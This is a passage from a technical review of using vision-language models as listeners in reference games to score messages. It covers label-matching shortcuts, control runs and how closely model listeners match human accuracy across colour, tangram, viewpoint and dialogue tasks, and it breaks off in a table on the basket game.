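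Two papers avoid the shortcut without filling the prompt with pictures. Vaduguru and colleagues showed the listener the four pictures at the start, then again in a new order just before the current trial. The prompt never needs more than eight pictures, and because the order changes, an old label no longer gives the answer. Their listener, based on Gemma-3-12B, did poorly at first, so they had to train it on 250 artificial games in this format. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* gave the listener the full text of the conversation and one picture of the current board, which the program updated after every move.

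A listener that handles shuffled labels poorly will score good messages too low. For scoring messages, it is better to train the listener or choose a stronger one than to keep the labels fixed, because a listener that can match labels will score poor messages too high, and those scores could be mistaken for evidence of clear messages.

### What the shortcut means for ICCA's speaker scores

Hua and Artzi also tested models as speakers and scored their messages with GPT-4 as the listener. They used the images-once version because GPT-4 came closest to human accuracy in that version. GPT-4 could therefore use the shortcut throughout the speaker experiments, but the shortcut does not affect all the results equally.

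In the first repetition, each target is new, so there is no earlier message about it to match. We can still learn about speakers' messages from the differences between speakers at this stage, within the limits of what GPT-4 could see.

A listener could use another trick in the first repetition, however. Each picture is the target once per repetition, and the feedback reveals every answer. A listener that ruled out earlier targets would have a one in four chance on the first trial, then one in three, one in two, and certainty on the last. Its average would be

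(1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) / 4 ≈ 52%,

even with no message and no pictures. The models of the time did not seem to do this, since they started at around 25% or lower with black pictures. A model that reasons at length might. The extra baskets in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, four in all, keep the listener's last choices from being trivial. Drawing each target at random, regardless of earlier ones, would also work.

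The accuracy figures are harder to trust from the second repetition on. IDEFICS and LLaVA mostly repeated their first message for each picture. The listener can easily match a repeated message to its old label even if the message describes the picture badly, so accuracy can rise without the messages improving. A speaker that changes its wording benefits less from this matching. GPT-4, for example, described one picture as "bridge construction", then "overpass work", then "concrete mixer".

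The main finding about speakers is that, without special instructions, none of the five models shortened its messages over the game as people do. This finding still holds because the researchers measured message length directly from the text, which does not depend on the listener's accuracy. The listener's choices could have influenced the speakers through the feedback, but a speaker has little reason to write more when the listener rarely makes mistakes.

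In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, the accuracy of two copies of GPT-5 rose from 56% to 99% over repeated rounds. The paper does not state whether the model's labels changed between rounds. If they stayed the same, label matching could account for some of the rise.

### History and feedback

The listener should get the earlier trials only if the message's intended readers will have seen them too. By the sixth repetition of one ICCA game, the human speaker's whole message for a photograph of a bowl of fruit against a black background was "black". That is enough for the speaker's partner but may not be enough for a newcomer.

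GPT-4's results fit this pattern. Its accuracy with and without history differed by 1.4 points in the first repetition and 7.4 points in the sixth. The gap grew mostly because accuracy fell in the version without history, where people's messages became harder to understand as they got shorter. The small rise in accuracy with history was not statistically significant.

The human speaker adjusted the replayed messages to the original partner's mistakes and cannot react to the model's. Hua and Artzi point out that this may make the game harder for the model than it was for the original partner.

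Feedback tells the listener which picture was correct. It helps partners settle on names in a repeated game, but it also makes label matching and elimination possible. Feedback serves no purpose when the messages are unrelated, so researchers can leave it out. If they keep it, they should shuffle the labels.

### What counts as an answer

ICCA's listener has to name a picture, just as a human player has to click on one. This forced choice makes models and people easy to compare and means a random guess is right 25% of the time, but a lucky guess scores the same as a confident correct answer.

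Letting the listener abstain shows which messages it can't resolve. Suppose it declines to answer 40 of 200 messages and gets 144 of the other 160 right. Its accuracy is 90% on the messages it answered but 72% on all of them. If it had guessed at random on the 40, it would have gotten about ten more right and scored 77%. A cautious listener can raise the 90% figure by refusing more often, so the number of refusals is essential for interpreting it.

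A penalty for errors changes when a guess is worthwhile. The tangram game of Wang and colleagues awards one point for a correct guess and deducts two for a wrong one. If the alternative were to pass for zero points, a listener with probability *p* of being right should guess only when

*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 2/3.

The listener could instead ask the speaker questions, which is closer to normal conversation. But success would then depend on the whole exchange, so it couldn't be used to score a single message.

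Researchers must also decide how to turn the listener's probabilities into a score. Suppose a listener gives the four pictures probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is the target. A program that always picks the most probable picture records a hit every time, while one that samples according to the probabilities records a hit 40% of the time. A score based on the probability itself, like that of Newman and colleagues, can distinguish this message from one that gives the target a probability of 0.95.

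Probabilities give more information per trial, but companies don't always release them, so Hua and Artzi had to leave GPT-4, Gemini and Claude out of one analysis. In the game, they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0 so that the listener gave its most probable answer. When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final label depends on the reasoning it has just produced, so several complete runs give a better idea of the model's uncertainty.

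### Reasoning effort and number of trials

Many current models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and studies have used different settings. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* turned reasoning off for GPT-5.2 so that it would reply quickly to human partners. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* used low reasoning effort for GPT-5, and Wang and colleagues used high effort.

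The basket game offers some evidence that this matters. Without reasoning, the accuracy of GPT-5.2 pairs fell from 92.2% in the first round to 76.6% in the fourth. With low, medium and high reasoning effort, fourth-round accuracy was 91.7%, 91.7% and 100%. But the researchers ran each of these settings at most twice, with 12 baskets per round, so one basket changes a run's accuracy for that round by 8.3 points. They also changed the reasoning effort for both players, so the improvement could have come from better messages or a better listener.

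More reasoning won't necessarily help a listener model interpret images. In *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test of multimodal models, the ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL-32B had similar accuracy on most types of image. In one example, the reasoning version read the basic structure of a diagram correctly but failed because it kept relying on a false assumption about one part of the diagram. Researchers should choose the listener's reasoning effort setting before they score any messages, and report it with the results.

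The number of trials determines how small a difference the score can detect. For an accuracy *A* over *N* independent trials, the standard error is

√(*A*(1 − *A*)/*N*),

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. An accuracy of 75% has a margin of about 6 points with 200 messages and 3 points with 1,000. GPT-4's rise from 88.9% to 91.2% in ICCA's standard version amounts to five more correct answers out of 216.

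Trials from the same game are not independent, because they share pictures and a speaker. New games therefore add more information than repeats of old ones, and confidence intervals should come from resampling whole games. The number of human answers needed to check a listener has to be calculated separately.

### Three control runs

Researchers can find most of these faults by rerunning the listener with the message or the pictures removed or changed. They should keep everything else the same, including the history and feedback, because the shortcuts often depend on the history and feedback.

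| Control run | What changes | Expected result with four pictures | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | Blank rectangles replace the pictures | 25% in every repetition | A label has leaked, or the listener is matching labels or eliminating earlier targets |
| No message | The current message is empty | 25% in every repetition | The target stands out or its label is predictable, or the listener is eliminating earlier targets |
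| Swapped messages | Each message is replaced by one for another target in the same set | Far below 25% for the original target, and normal accuracy for the picture that the message describes | The listener is getting the answer from something other than the message |

When messages are swapped, a listener whose normal accuracy is *A* with *K* pictures should choose the original target in (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1) of trials, if its errors are spread evenly. For an accuracy of 85% with four pictures, that is 5%.

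Swapping messages won't reveal label matching. If the labels are fixed and the listener receives "dirty truck" when the target is another picture, it can still match the message to its old label, B, and pass the test without using the pictures. The no-image run reveals label matching only if it covers the whole game, since ICCA's models, when shown black pictures, were no better than chance in the first repetition but improved later.

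Similar controls are common in tests of multimodal models. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish test, has one run without the image and another without the question but with the image and any answer options. *ASTERISM* (2026) adds a run that shows only one of several images. Even on questions that required more than one image, most of the wrong answers models gave when they saw all the images matched an answer they had given when they saw only one. A listener that relies on a single image in this way might accept the first photograph that fits "a grey cat on a windowsill" without comparing it with the others.

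The results of a no-image run need a correction for chance. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) defines the share of accuracy that remains without the image as

*ρ* = (*a*_blind − *c*) / (*a*_image − *c*),

where *a*_blind and *a*_image are the accuracies without and with the image, and *c* is the chance level. If a listener scores 85% with four pictures and 40% without them, the simple ratio is 0.47, but *ρ* is (40 − 25)/(85 − 25) = 0.25. The correction can change a comparison completely. Two existing tests, BLINK and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, had simple ratios of 0.83 and 0.85 for the same model, but their corrected values were 0.27 and 0.66.

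Repeating a control helps to distinguish leaked answers from lucky guesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 522 visual tasks three times each, with the images and videos removed. It passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 every time, so most of the passes were lucky guesses.

The listener's explanations can't replace these runs, because the listener can cite visual evidence from an image it wasn't given. In one of the 522 tasks, the question was what had created a "muddy channel" that rescue workers were clearing. Without the image, GPT-6 Astra answered that it was a flash flood or a flow of mud and debris, and cited exposed roots and uprooted trees as visible evidence.

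## How model and human listeners compare on people's messages, from easy tasks to hard ones

A listener that passes these control runs uses both the message and the pictures, but it may still understand less than a person would, or misunderstand different messages. The most direct test is to give it messages that people wrote for other people and compare its choices with the recorded choices of the human listeners. On ordinary photographs, the difference was fairly small by early 2024, when GPT-4 found the target for about nine in ten messages in ICCA's standard version and people found it for almost all of them. Harder games use distractors with similar colours, shapes that have no names, rooms that the speaker and listener see from different places, and messages that rely on an earlier conversation.

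### Similar colours and nine-square grids

*Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* tested nine open models from 2024 and early 2025 as listeners, using records of two games between people. One is the game with three nine-square colour grids. The other is simpler because the three candidates are plain patches of colour, and it was played 948 times, for 50 rounds each. Each model saw the candidates side by side in one image, read everything the two players had typed, and answered "left", "middle" or "right", so chance is 33%. Both games have three levels of difficulty. The easiest is "far", where the distractors' colours are easiest to tell from the target's, followed by "split" and then "close", the hardest.

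| Game | Listener | Far | Split | Close | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patches | People | 97.0% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Colour patches | Qwen2-VL 72B | 95.1% | 86.9% | 80.3% | 87.5% |
| Colour patches | LLaVA 34B | 93.1% | 77.4% | 70.2% | 80.3% |
| Colour grids | People | 96.0% | 92.4% | 89.8% | 92.7% |
| Colour grids | Qwen2-VL 72B | 70.2% | 66.0% | 63.2% | 66.5% |
| Colour grids | LLaVA 34B | 38.8% | 38.2% | 36.6% | 37.9% |

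Closer colours make the game harder for both people and models, but they hardly change the gap between people and Qwen2-VL 72B, the best of the nine models. From the far to the close condition, that gap grows from 1.9 to 3.0 points on patches and from 25.8 to 26.6 points on grids. Replacing patches with grids widens it by about 24 points in every condition. Closer colours widen the gap more for weaker models. LLaVA 34B trails people by 3.9 points on far patches and 13.1 points on close ones, but switching to grids widens its gap by at least another 40 points in each condition.

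People did slightly better on the grids than on the patches, perhaps because a speaker with nine squares to choose from can usually find one that stands out. Human accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of which tasks will be hard for a model.

Qwen2-VL 72B did much worse than people on grids even when the wording was simple. On conversations of five words or fewer in which at least a third of the words were basic colour terms such as "green", it scored 65.9% and people scored 94.5%. Position words explain part of the gap, because the models tended to mistake them for the labels the researchers had chosen for the grids. When "middle" was the only position word in the conversation, Qwen2-VL 72B was right 55.8% of the time, compared with 71.0% for "left" and 74.9% for "right". Even 74.9% is far below what people achieved.

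The people in the table also had an advantage over the models because they were the speakers' original partners and could ask questions, while the models could only read the questions and answers afterwards.

On grids, the better of two newer models came close to human accuracy. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* used the same records, but with the labels "first", "second" and "third" and only the speaker's first message as the text. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, from 2025, scored 71% on the full dataset. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-5 from the same year, scored 91% on a sample of about 500 rounds, on which people scored 94%.

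| Listener on the sample | Far | Split | Close | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 86% | 75% | 68% | 77% |

Qwen2-VL 72B trailed people by 26 points, while GPT-5-mini, released about a year later, trailed by 3, although the change of labels may have helped. The earlier model's gap was roughly the same at every level, whereas GPT-5-mini trailed by 4 points with close distractors and led by 1 with far ones. The researchers left out 19 rounds in which GPT-5-mini gave no answer. If we count those as failures, its accuracy falls to about 88%. There were also so few rounds that the margin of error is between 2 and 3 points, so the figures can't show whether a small gap remains.

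### Shapes without names

Unlike colours, tangram figures have no widely shared names, so a speaker has to say what the shape looks like, and the listener has to see the likeness. In *TRACE*, Bingham (2026) tested six models released between 2021 and 2023 on 991 first-round messages from a game with 12 tangrams, giving them each message on its own. The models were CLIP, SigLIP and related models, which convert a text and a picture into lists of numbers and measure how well the two match. Their accuracy ranged from 15% to 39%, where chance is 8.3%. The original human listeners had scored 77% when they chose without replying to the speaker and 80% when they exchanged messages first.

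That small difference doesn't mean that questions are of little use, since people presumably ask them when a message is unclear.

Bingham gives three reasons why the models did badly. They learned mostly from photographs, and a tangram is a plain black outline. People's messages, such as "spy vs. spy guy walking with a flag", are informal, often metaphorical and little like captions. Finally, all 12 figures consist of the same seven pieces, so a model that correctly recognises a human figure may still have several to choose from. Wrapping the message in a phrase such as "a black tangram silhouette of", an obvious remedy, lowered the accuracy of two CLIP models by 5 to 6 points, possibly because it made all the messages more alike.

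The chat models that researchers now use as listeners are much more complex than a matching model of this kind, but those tested on single tangram messages also struggled. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) tested four open chat models from 2024 and 2025: Qwen2.5-VL 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.2 11B and Kimi-VL. All four were only slightly above chance when they had no earlier rounds to learn from.

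Human readers who had never met the speaker did much better. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues showed 60 people single exchanges from the first and last rounds of other people's tangram games, in random order. These readers found the target 62% of the time. Their accuracy is a better standard for a simulated listener than that of the original partners, because the partners had followed the game from the start and could reply.

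Some less direct evidence comes from stronger models. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, pairs made up of one person and GPT-5 did poorly at a repeated tangram game. The partners took turns as speaker, so the result can't show how much of the difficulty came from the model's listening.

### Two viewpoints on one room

In the games so far, both players see the same pictures, even if the order differs. Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024), in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, instead put the speaker and the listener at different places in a realistic 3D room with three balls. The speaker saw the target in blue and the other two in red, while the listener saw all three in red. The speaker had to describe where the target was, and the listener had to choose it. A random guess would be right 33% of the time.

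Descriptions such as "on your left" and "closest to me" are easy for people to write here but hard to interpret. To interpret "closest to me", the listener has to work out where the speaker is standing, but the listener could see the speaker in only 26% of the scenes.

People wrote 2,970 descriptions of 1,485 scenes. Human pairs succeeded 87.6% of the time on average. The best model listener, Ferret, a 2023 model built to connect phrases with regions of an image, found 69.2% of the targets. GPT-4o, from 2024, did slightly worse. The researchers took the majority choice of three human listeners for each description, which tends to be more accurate than one person's choice, so the gap between the models and a typical individual listener is probably somewhat smaller.

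They also trained a program to place the balls where a pair of GPT-4o models would fail. On people's descriptions, this lowered human accuracy from 90.2% to 84.9% and Ferret's from 70.1% to 68.2%. The harder arrangements thus narrowed the gap, whereas with the colours they had only failed to widen it. The different viewpoints are a likely cause of the gap, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect, because the models also had to choose among sets of box coordinates while people clicked on a ball.

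Tang and colleagues gave the same listeners descriptions that two models had written. These are the results for scenes with randomly placed balls:

| Listener | People's descriptions | GPT-4o's | LLaVA-1.5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.2% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| Ferret | 70.1% | 67.8% | 59.1% |
| Groma | 64.3% | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o | 67.6% | 61.1% | 50.9% |

Groma, another model designed to locate things in images, scored 26 points lower than people on people's descriptions but almost 7 points higher on LLaVA-1.5's. Ferret also beat people on LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, by about 4 points. When the balls were in the harder positions, people scored 56.1%, ahead of Groma at 55.4% and Ferret at 52.8%.

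Human listeners' accuracy fell by 35 points from the best speaker to the worst, while Groma's varied by less than 5 points. A researcher who used Groma to compare the three speakers would conclude that GPT-4o described the balls slightly better than people did. Testing Groma only on people's messages would have shown that it was a weak listener, but not that it would favour the models' messages.

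### Messages that rely on an earlier conversation

Partners who play repeatedly settle on short names, and an outsider who sees only those names lacks the history behind them. Tan and colleagues tested how much that history helps a model by varying which earlier rounds appeared in the prompt. They used ten tangram games in which the players had developed unusual names.

The models were about 80% accurate when the prompt contained all the earlier rounds of the same game in order. Accuracy was only 30% to 50% when the rounds came from other games, and it was also low when the prompt contained the right game but left out every earlier round about the target shape. To do well, the models needed an earlier message about the same shape from the same players.

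The model could have done this by matching labels rather than learning a private vocabulary. The 12 figures appeared in one image with fixed letters from A to L, and the prompt gave the correct letter for every earlier round. Without the image, the models started at or near chance. Most did worse than with it, but Llama 3.2 did better in most conditions. The 80% result therefore isn't evidence that a model listener understands such names as people do. The human readers in this experiment were told only whether each of their answers was right, so they also got less feedback than the models.

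People benefit from the history too. Boyce and colleagues found that readers who saw a game's messages in their original order had about 2.2 times the odds of choosing correctly as readers who saw them shuffled. Taking part in the game had a larger effect (an odds ratio of 4.35), though the original players may also have tried harder.

Real conversation adds another difficulty because a description may emerge over several turns of suggestion and correction. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, had models read transcripts of ten pairs of students who matched pictures of baskets and dogs. Two researchers had collected the conversations in 2001 but never published them, so the models could not have seen them in training. In each of four rounds, the listener had to choose ten of 13 pictures and put them in the speaker's order. A random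 guess has a 1 in 13 (7.7%) chance of being right for each position.

The student listeners made no errors in any round. The larger commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had average accuracies between 45.8% and 76.5%, depending on the model, the round and where in the series they started reading. The open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, scored between 4.4% and 42.8%. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

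The comparison with the students puts the models at a disadvantage, because the students could interrupt and ask questions. Wang and colleagues did not test human overhearers, people who could only listen, but they cite a 1989 experiment by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark in which overhearers scored about 80% in the first round and 90% in the fourth. Those who began listening in the third round scored 68% to 73%. The two experiments used different conversations, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the best models were closer to a human overhearer than the students' 100% implies. The models also had the whole transcript, while the 1989 overhearers had to keep up with speech.

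Several follow-up runs with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL 32B help to locate the difficulty:

- **One description at a time.** In the first round, separate descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 15.8 points on dogs, and Qwen's by 17.0 points on baskets and 13.4 on dogs. GPT-4o's gain on baskets, 4.4 points, was not statistically significant. Much of the trouble therefore came from keeping track of a long conversation.
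- **All four rounds at once.** GPT-4o's accuracy in the second to fourth rounds fell by between 14 and 26 points, so more text made things worse.
- **Correct answers after each round.** Feedback made no significant difference to either model.

The first result is somewhat encouraging for researchers who want to score single messages, because a simulated listener usually gets one description and a few pictures. But they would be wrong to assume that a score from that simple task also holds for a listener that has to follow a whole dialogue.

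A later model gave similar results. When people described baskets to GPT-5.2 in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, accuracy started lower than in any other pairing and did not improve over four rounds, while human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%. But the researchers had turned off the model's reasoning, and the partners could talk freely, so this result doesn't establish how well GPT-5.2 interprets a finished message.

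### Ceiling effects

A test has a ceiling effect when scores are too close to the maximum to separate good listeners from better ones. ICCA has this problem because people almost never made a mistake. A model that scores 100% on the same messages can handle clear descriptions of distinct photographs, but we learn very little about how it would handle unclear descriptions, because the set contains almost none.

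High accuracy also makes two listeners look more alike than they are. Suppose their accuracies are *p* and *q* and that their errors are unrelated. The share of messages on which both succeed or both fail is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If two listeners are each right on 95% of messages (*p* = *q* = 0.95) and their errors are independent, they agree on 90.5% of messages. If each is right on 75%, they agree on 62.5%. An agreement of 90% between a model and people is therefore impressive only if it is clearly higher than independent errors would produce at the same accuracies.

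In the overhearing experiments, GPT-4o's accuracy on the first-round basket conversations was 32 points higher for one pair of students than for another, although both pairs had completed the task perfectly. The difference might reflect how easily an outsider could follow each conversation, but it did not depend on the number of words, sentences or turns. The arrangement of the pictures also affected accuracy. When the researchers changed only the arrangement, the middle half of a model's scores for a conversation typically spanned about 20 points, or two of the ten pictures. A ranking of the pairs from a single run would therefore partly reflect how the pictures were arranged.

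Harder distractors can bring scores down from the ceiling. In the patches game, the close condition lowered human accuracy to 83.3%, which left enough failures to compare, and Qwen2-VL 72B stayed within 3 points of people in that condition. Scores near the floor can also hide differences in difficulty. LLaVA 34B scored between 36.6% and 38.8% on every level of the grids game, so its scores barely reflected a change in difficulty that people noticed.

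If the score is supposed to predict human success, a listener that solves messages most people can't will score those messages too high, so accuracy above the human level is no advantage.

### Equal averages and different failures

Two listeners can have the same average accuracy and still disagree about which messages are good. Imagine 100 messages, of which 20 depend on telling left from right and a different 20 contain a rare word. If a model fails on the first 20 and people fail on the second 20, both score 80%, but they agree on only 60 messages. Their averages match only because the batch contains equal numbers of left-right and rare-word messages. If another speaker's 100 messages include 40 that depend on left and right and a different 20 with rare words, the model's score drops to 60%, while people still score 80%.

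Neither colour study reports whether the models and people failed in the same rounds. On the sample of grids, people missed about 29 rounds and GPT-5-mini about 43. The model could have missed all of the rounds that people missed, or none of them. Some overlap is likely, because a speaker who describes the wrong grid will mislead any listener.

The tangram experiments did compare individual messages, and agreement between the model and human listeners was weak. Boyce and colleagues trained a small network on top of CLIP to choose among the 12 figures, which raised its accuracy from 31% to 55%. They then selected 217 messages covering the full range of the network's confidence and showed each one to about 18 people. The probability the network gave the target had a correlation of 0.33 with the share of people who picked it, so it accounted for about a tenth of the variation in human success.

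Description length also affected the network and the readers differently. The network did better with shorter descriptions, perhaps because they resemble captions. Readers did no better with shorter descriptions, and in one of two experiments they did slightly better with longer ones. Using such a network to select speakers would therefore favor those that leave out details people find useful, or at least harmless.

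For chat models that saw the game in order, Tan and colleagues found correlations with human accuracy of 0.10 to 0.27 on individual trials. For comparison, they measured how well people agree with one another by repeatedly splitting the readers into two random halves and comparing the halves' accuracies on each trial. The average correlation was 0.42.

This comparison flatters the models, because each half of the readers is a smaller and noisier sample than the whole group. If *r* is the correlation between the halves, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full group as

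2*r* / (1 + *r*) = 0.84 / 1.42 ≈ 0.59.

Perfect estimates of each message's true difficulty for people would then correlate at about √0.59 ≈ 0.77 with the observed human accuracies. The highest correlation among the four models was about a third of that.

In another condition, with trials from mixed games in random order, the correlations rose to between 0.55 and 0.61. Here the researchers averaged the results for each trial before comparing them, which removes noise and can raise correlations. The models may also track human difficulty better when there is no relevant history to exploit. These figures are more encouraging for simulated listeners, which are usually given a single, unrelated message.

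Their analysis of words suggests where models and people differ. On the mixed trials, models trailed people by 18.6 points on average. The gap was wider for messages with body parts such as "leg" and "arm", or with words such as "behind" and "up", but no wider than average for "person", "triangle" or "square". Models fell further behind people when they had to see a triangle as somebody's foot than when the message described literal shapes or whole figures.

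Rerunning the model won't reveal this kind of error. On the colour grids, GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in 99% of its runs on average, but its accuracy was only 91%. Its requests for clarification were a better sign of likely errors. When the researchers allowed it to ask a question, it did so in 13% of rounds, and its earlier accuracy on those rounds was 71%. Qwen2.5-VL 72B asked in 24% of rounds in the same sample, but it had been no less accurate on those rounds than on the rest.

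### Tasks where a model can stand in for people

The games have different chance levels, so raw gaps between the model and people are hard to compare. The last column of this table therefore divides the model's improvement over chance by people's.

| Task, with messages from people | Model listener | Model | People | Share of human improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patches | Qwen2-VL 72B (2024) | 87.5% | 90.0% | 0.96 |
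| Colour grids | GPT-5-mini (2025) | 91% | 94% | 0.95 |
| Overheard conversations, best average | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | 76.5% | 100% | 0.75 |
| Rooms seen from two viewpoints | Ferret (2023) | 69.2% | 87.6% | 0.66 |
| Single tangram messages | SigLIP-large (2023) | 39.5% | 77% | 0.45 |

There is good evidence for colours, and probably for distinct photographs, that a capable model can replace human listeners when researchers need an average over many human-written messages. The evidence for grids comes from one model, GPT-5-mini, and about 500 rounds. But that model is more than a year old, and the current leading models are unlikely to do much worse.

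The other three rows offer no such support. They describe models from 2023 and 2024, so today's models may do far better, as happened with the grids. Researchers who want to use a current model for tangrams, viewpoints or dialogue should first test it on people's messages from that task, because success with colours is little evidence that a model can, for example, recognise a tangram described as a dancer.

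Using the score to accept or reject individual messages requires stronger evidence, because the listener must then fail on the same messages that people fail on. None of these experiments shows that it does, even for colours.

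## How model listeners score messages written by models

The comparisons so far mostly used messages written by people, but researchers usually want a simulated listener to score messages written by models. Even a listener that understands people well can give misleading scores for these messages, because it may also succeed with a model's message that people can't use.

### Captions that worked for a model but not for people

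The most direct test is to give messages written by people and by a model to both human and model listeners. *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) did this with sets of ten frames from the same video scene, one of which was the target. People had written their captions with all ten frames in view, while ClipCap, a captioning program, saw only the target. Crowdworkers and CLIP, a model that matches text to images, then used the captions to pick the target. A random guess would be right 10% of the time.

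| Listener | People's captions | ClipCap's captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 16.3% | 50.0% |

People could hardly use ClipCap's captions to identify the target frame, because the captions were vague and often wrong. CLIP did far better with them than with people's careful captions. Its 50.0% score with ClipCap's captions is inflated, because the researchers chose the sets so that CLIP would succeed with those captions on half of them. On all 1,872 sets, CLIP scored 27.9% with ClipCap's captions and 17.4% with people's. Still, ClipCap's captions helped CLIP tell similar frames apart. When the only distractors were the frames just before and after the target, CLIP was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance.

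A table like this allows a simple calculation. If *A*(*s*, *l*) is the accuracy when speaker *s* writes and listener *l* reads, then for two types of player, *x* and *y*,

*M* = ½[*A*(*x*, *x*) + *A*(*y*, *y*)] − ½[*A*(*x*, *y*) + *A*(*y*, *x*)].

Each type speaks once and listens once in each half of the formula, so general differences in skill cancel out. *M* is zero if accuracy is the speaker's skill plus the listener's, and positive if players do better with their own type. Here *M* is 37.6 points, or about 26 using CLIP's accuracies from the full set.

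ClipCap uses CLIP's image encoder, so the speaker and listener encoded images in much the same way. This is an extreme case of a same-family advantage, a listener's greater success with messages from its own model or a closely related one. It differs from a rating judge's preference for its own model's text because the listener has to find a target. Dessì and colleagues tested only one pair of systems, both from 2021, and the captioner could not see the distractors. The result shows that a model can get useful information from captions that are useless to people, but it does not show how often current models do so.

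### Flags described by GPT-4o

*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* provides some evidence from a newer model, GPT-4o. The model described artificial flags, and 15 people and several models had to choose the right flag from ten. When GPT-4o wrote up to five words of ordinary English, people chose correctly 85% of the time and a GPT-4o listener 97%. When it had to invent a concise vocabulary for the flags, which none of the listeners saw, and send a single word, such as a blend of two English words, people's accuracy fell to 43% and the GPT-4o listener's to 71%.

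GPT-4o's score would therefore have overestimated people's scores by 12 points in ordinary English and by 28 with the concise vocabulary. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may simply have been better at the task, or better at interpreting a speaker with a similar architecture.

The other models' results help a little in choosing between these explanations. Qwen2-VL 72B, from a different company, scored 93% in ordinary English, so a strong listener could beat people without being related to the speaker. With the concise vocabulary, Qwen scored 48%, close to people and 23 points below GPT-4o, which looks more like a same-family advantage. But these listeners were not given flag descriptions written by people, so GPT-4o could also have been unusually good at guessing the meaning of strange words from any source.

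The paper also reports that related models can sometimes interpret messages that people and other models find hard to read.

### GPT-5 and people in a repeated tangram game

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* had pairs play 50 rounds of a game with a grid of ten tangram figures. In each round, one player described a marked figure, the other tried to pick it out, and both then saw the correct answer. The players swapped roles after every round, and each figure was the target once in every block of ten rounds. The pairs were two people, two copies of GPT-5, or a person and GPT-5. The researchers kept data from 109 participants, who didn't know in advance whether their partner was a person or GPT-5.

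| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per message, first block | Words per message, last block | Mainly analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 | 68% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 | 5% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | Between the other two | About 30 | 24% |

The last column gives the share of messages that compared the figure to something, such as "the ice skater". GPT-5's messages to its copy were mostly lists of shapes and angles, sometimes mixed with a comparison. The copies improved quickly, reaching 86% in the second block. A researcher using GPT-5 as the listener would have concluded that its messages had become almost perfect, but mixed pairs still failed in about 30% of rounds.

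Those failures include rounds in which the person spoke and GPT-5 listened, and the paper doesn't break down the mixed pairs' accuracy by who spoke. Their 54% accuracy in the first block could be an average of 70% when GPT-5 spoke and 38% when the person spoke, or the reverse, so we can't tell exactly how well people understood GPT-5's messages.

The combined figure is still informative because *M* depends only on the average of the two mixed cases. If only skill mattered, the mixed pairs should have scored halfway between the other two groups, at 68.5% in the first block and 96% in the last. They scored 14.5 points lower than that in the first block and about 26 points lower in the last. Adding percentages is crude near 100%, but a lack of general skill can't easily explain why partners who do so well with their own kind reach only 70% together in the last block.

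In the first of the two blocks, two copies of GPT-5 did barely better than mixed pairs, and *M* was high because people understood each other well. The copies did clearly better only when the figures began to reappear. In this game, then, GPT-5's large advantage with its own messages depended on repetition, and there is no clear sign of it in messages about new figures.

The researchers split one result by role. Players reused more of a description's wording if it had succeeded in the previous block, except when GPT-5 was speaking to a person, where success made no significant difference. A person who had learned what one of GPT-5's descriptions meant might therefore have to interpret a new one next time.

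### Shorter messages did not close the gap

In a second experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its messages very short and shorten them further as the game went on. The description of a figure might start as "leaping dancer" with several details about triangles and end as just "leaping dancer". They compared 39 pairs with this prompt, 39 with the original prompt and 32 human pairs.

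Messages in the mixed pairs became as short as those between people and had a similar mix of analogies and geometry. GPT-5 now also reused successful wording. Accuracy improved slightly over the original prompt (*p* = 0.04) but stayed far below that of human pairs. 59% of people believed that their GPT-5 partner was human, a rate no different from guessing.

Two copies of GPT-5 with the new prompt were concise and highly accurate when they played together. The researchers had developed the prompt by watching such pairs play and revising it until the messages resembled people's in style and length. Only games with human partners showed that the prompt hadn't solved the problem, because the results from the model pairs gave no sign of it.

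### All four pairings in the basket game

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* kept the roles fixed, so readers can compare listeners for the same type of speaker. The speaker described 12 baskets in a given order, and the listener had to put them in that order. The partners played four rounds with the same baskets in a new order each time and could exchange as many typed messages as they liked. The model was GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off.

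| Speaker | Listener | Pairs | Accuracy, first round | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
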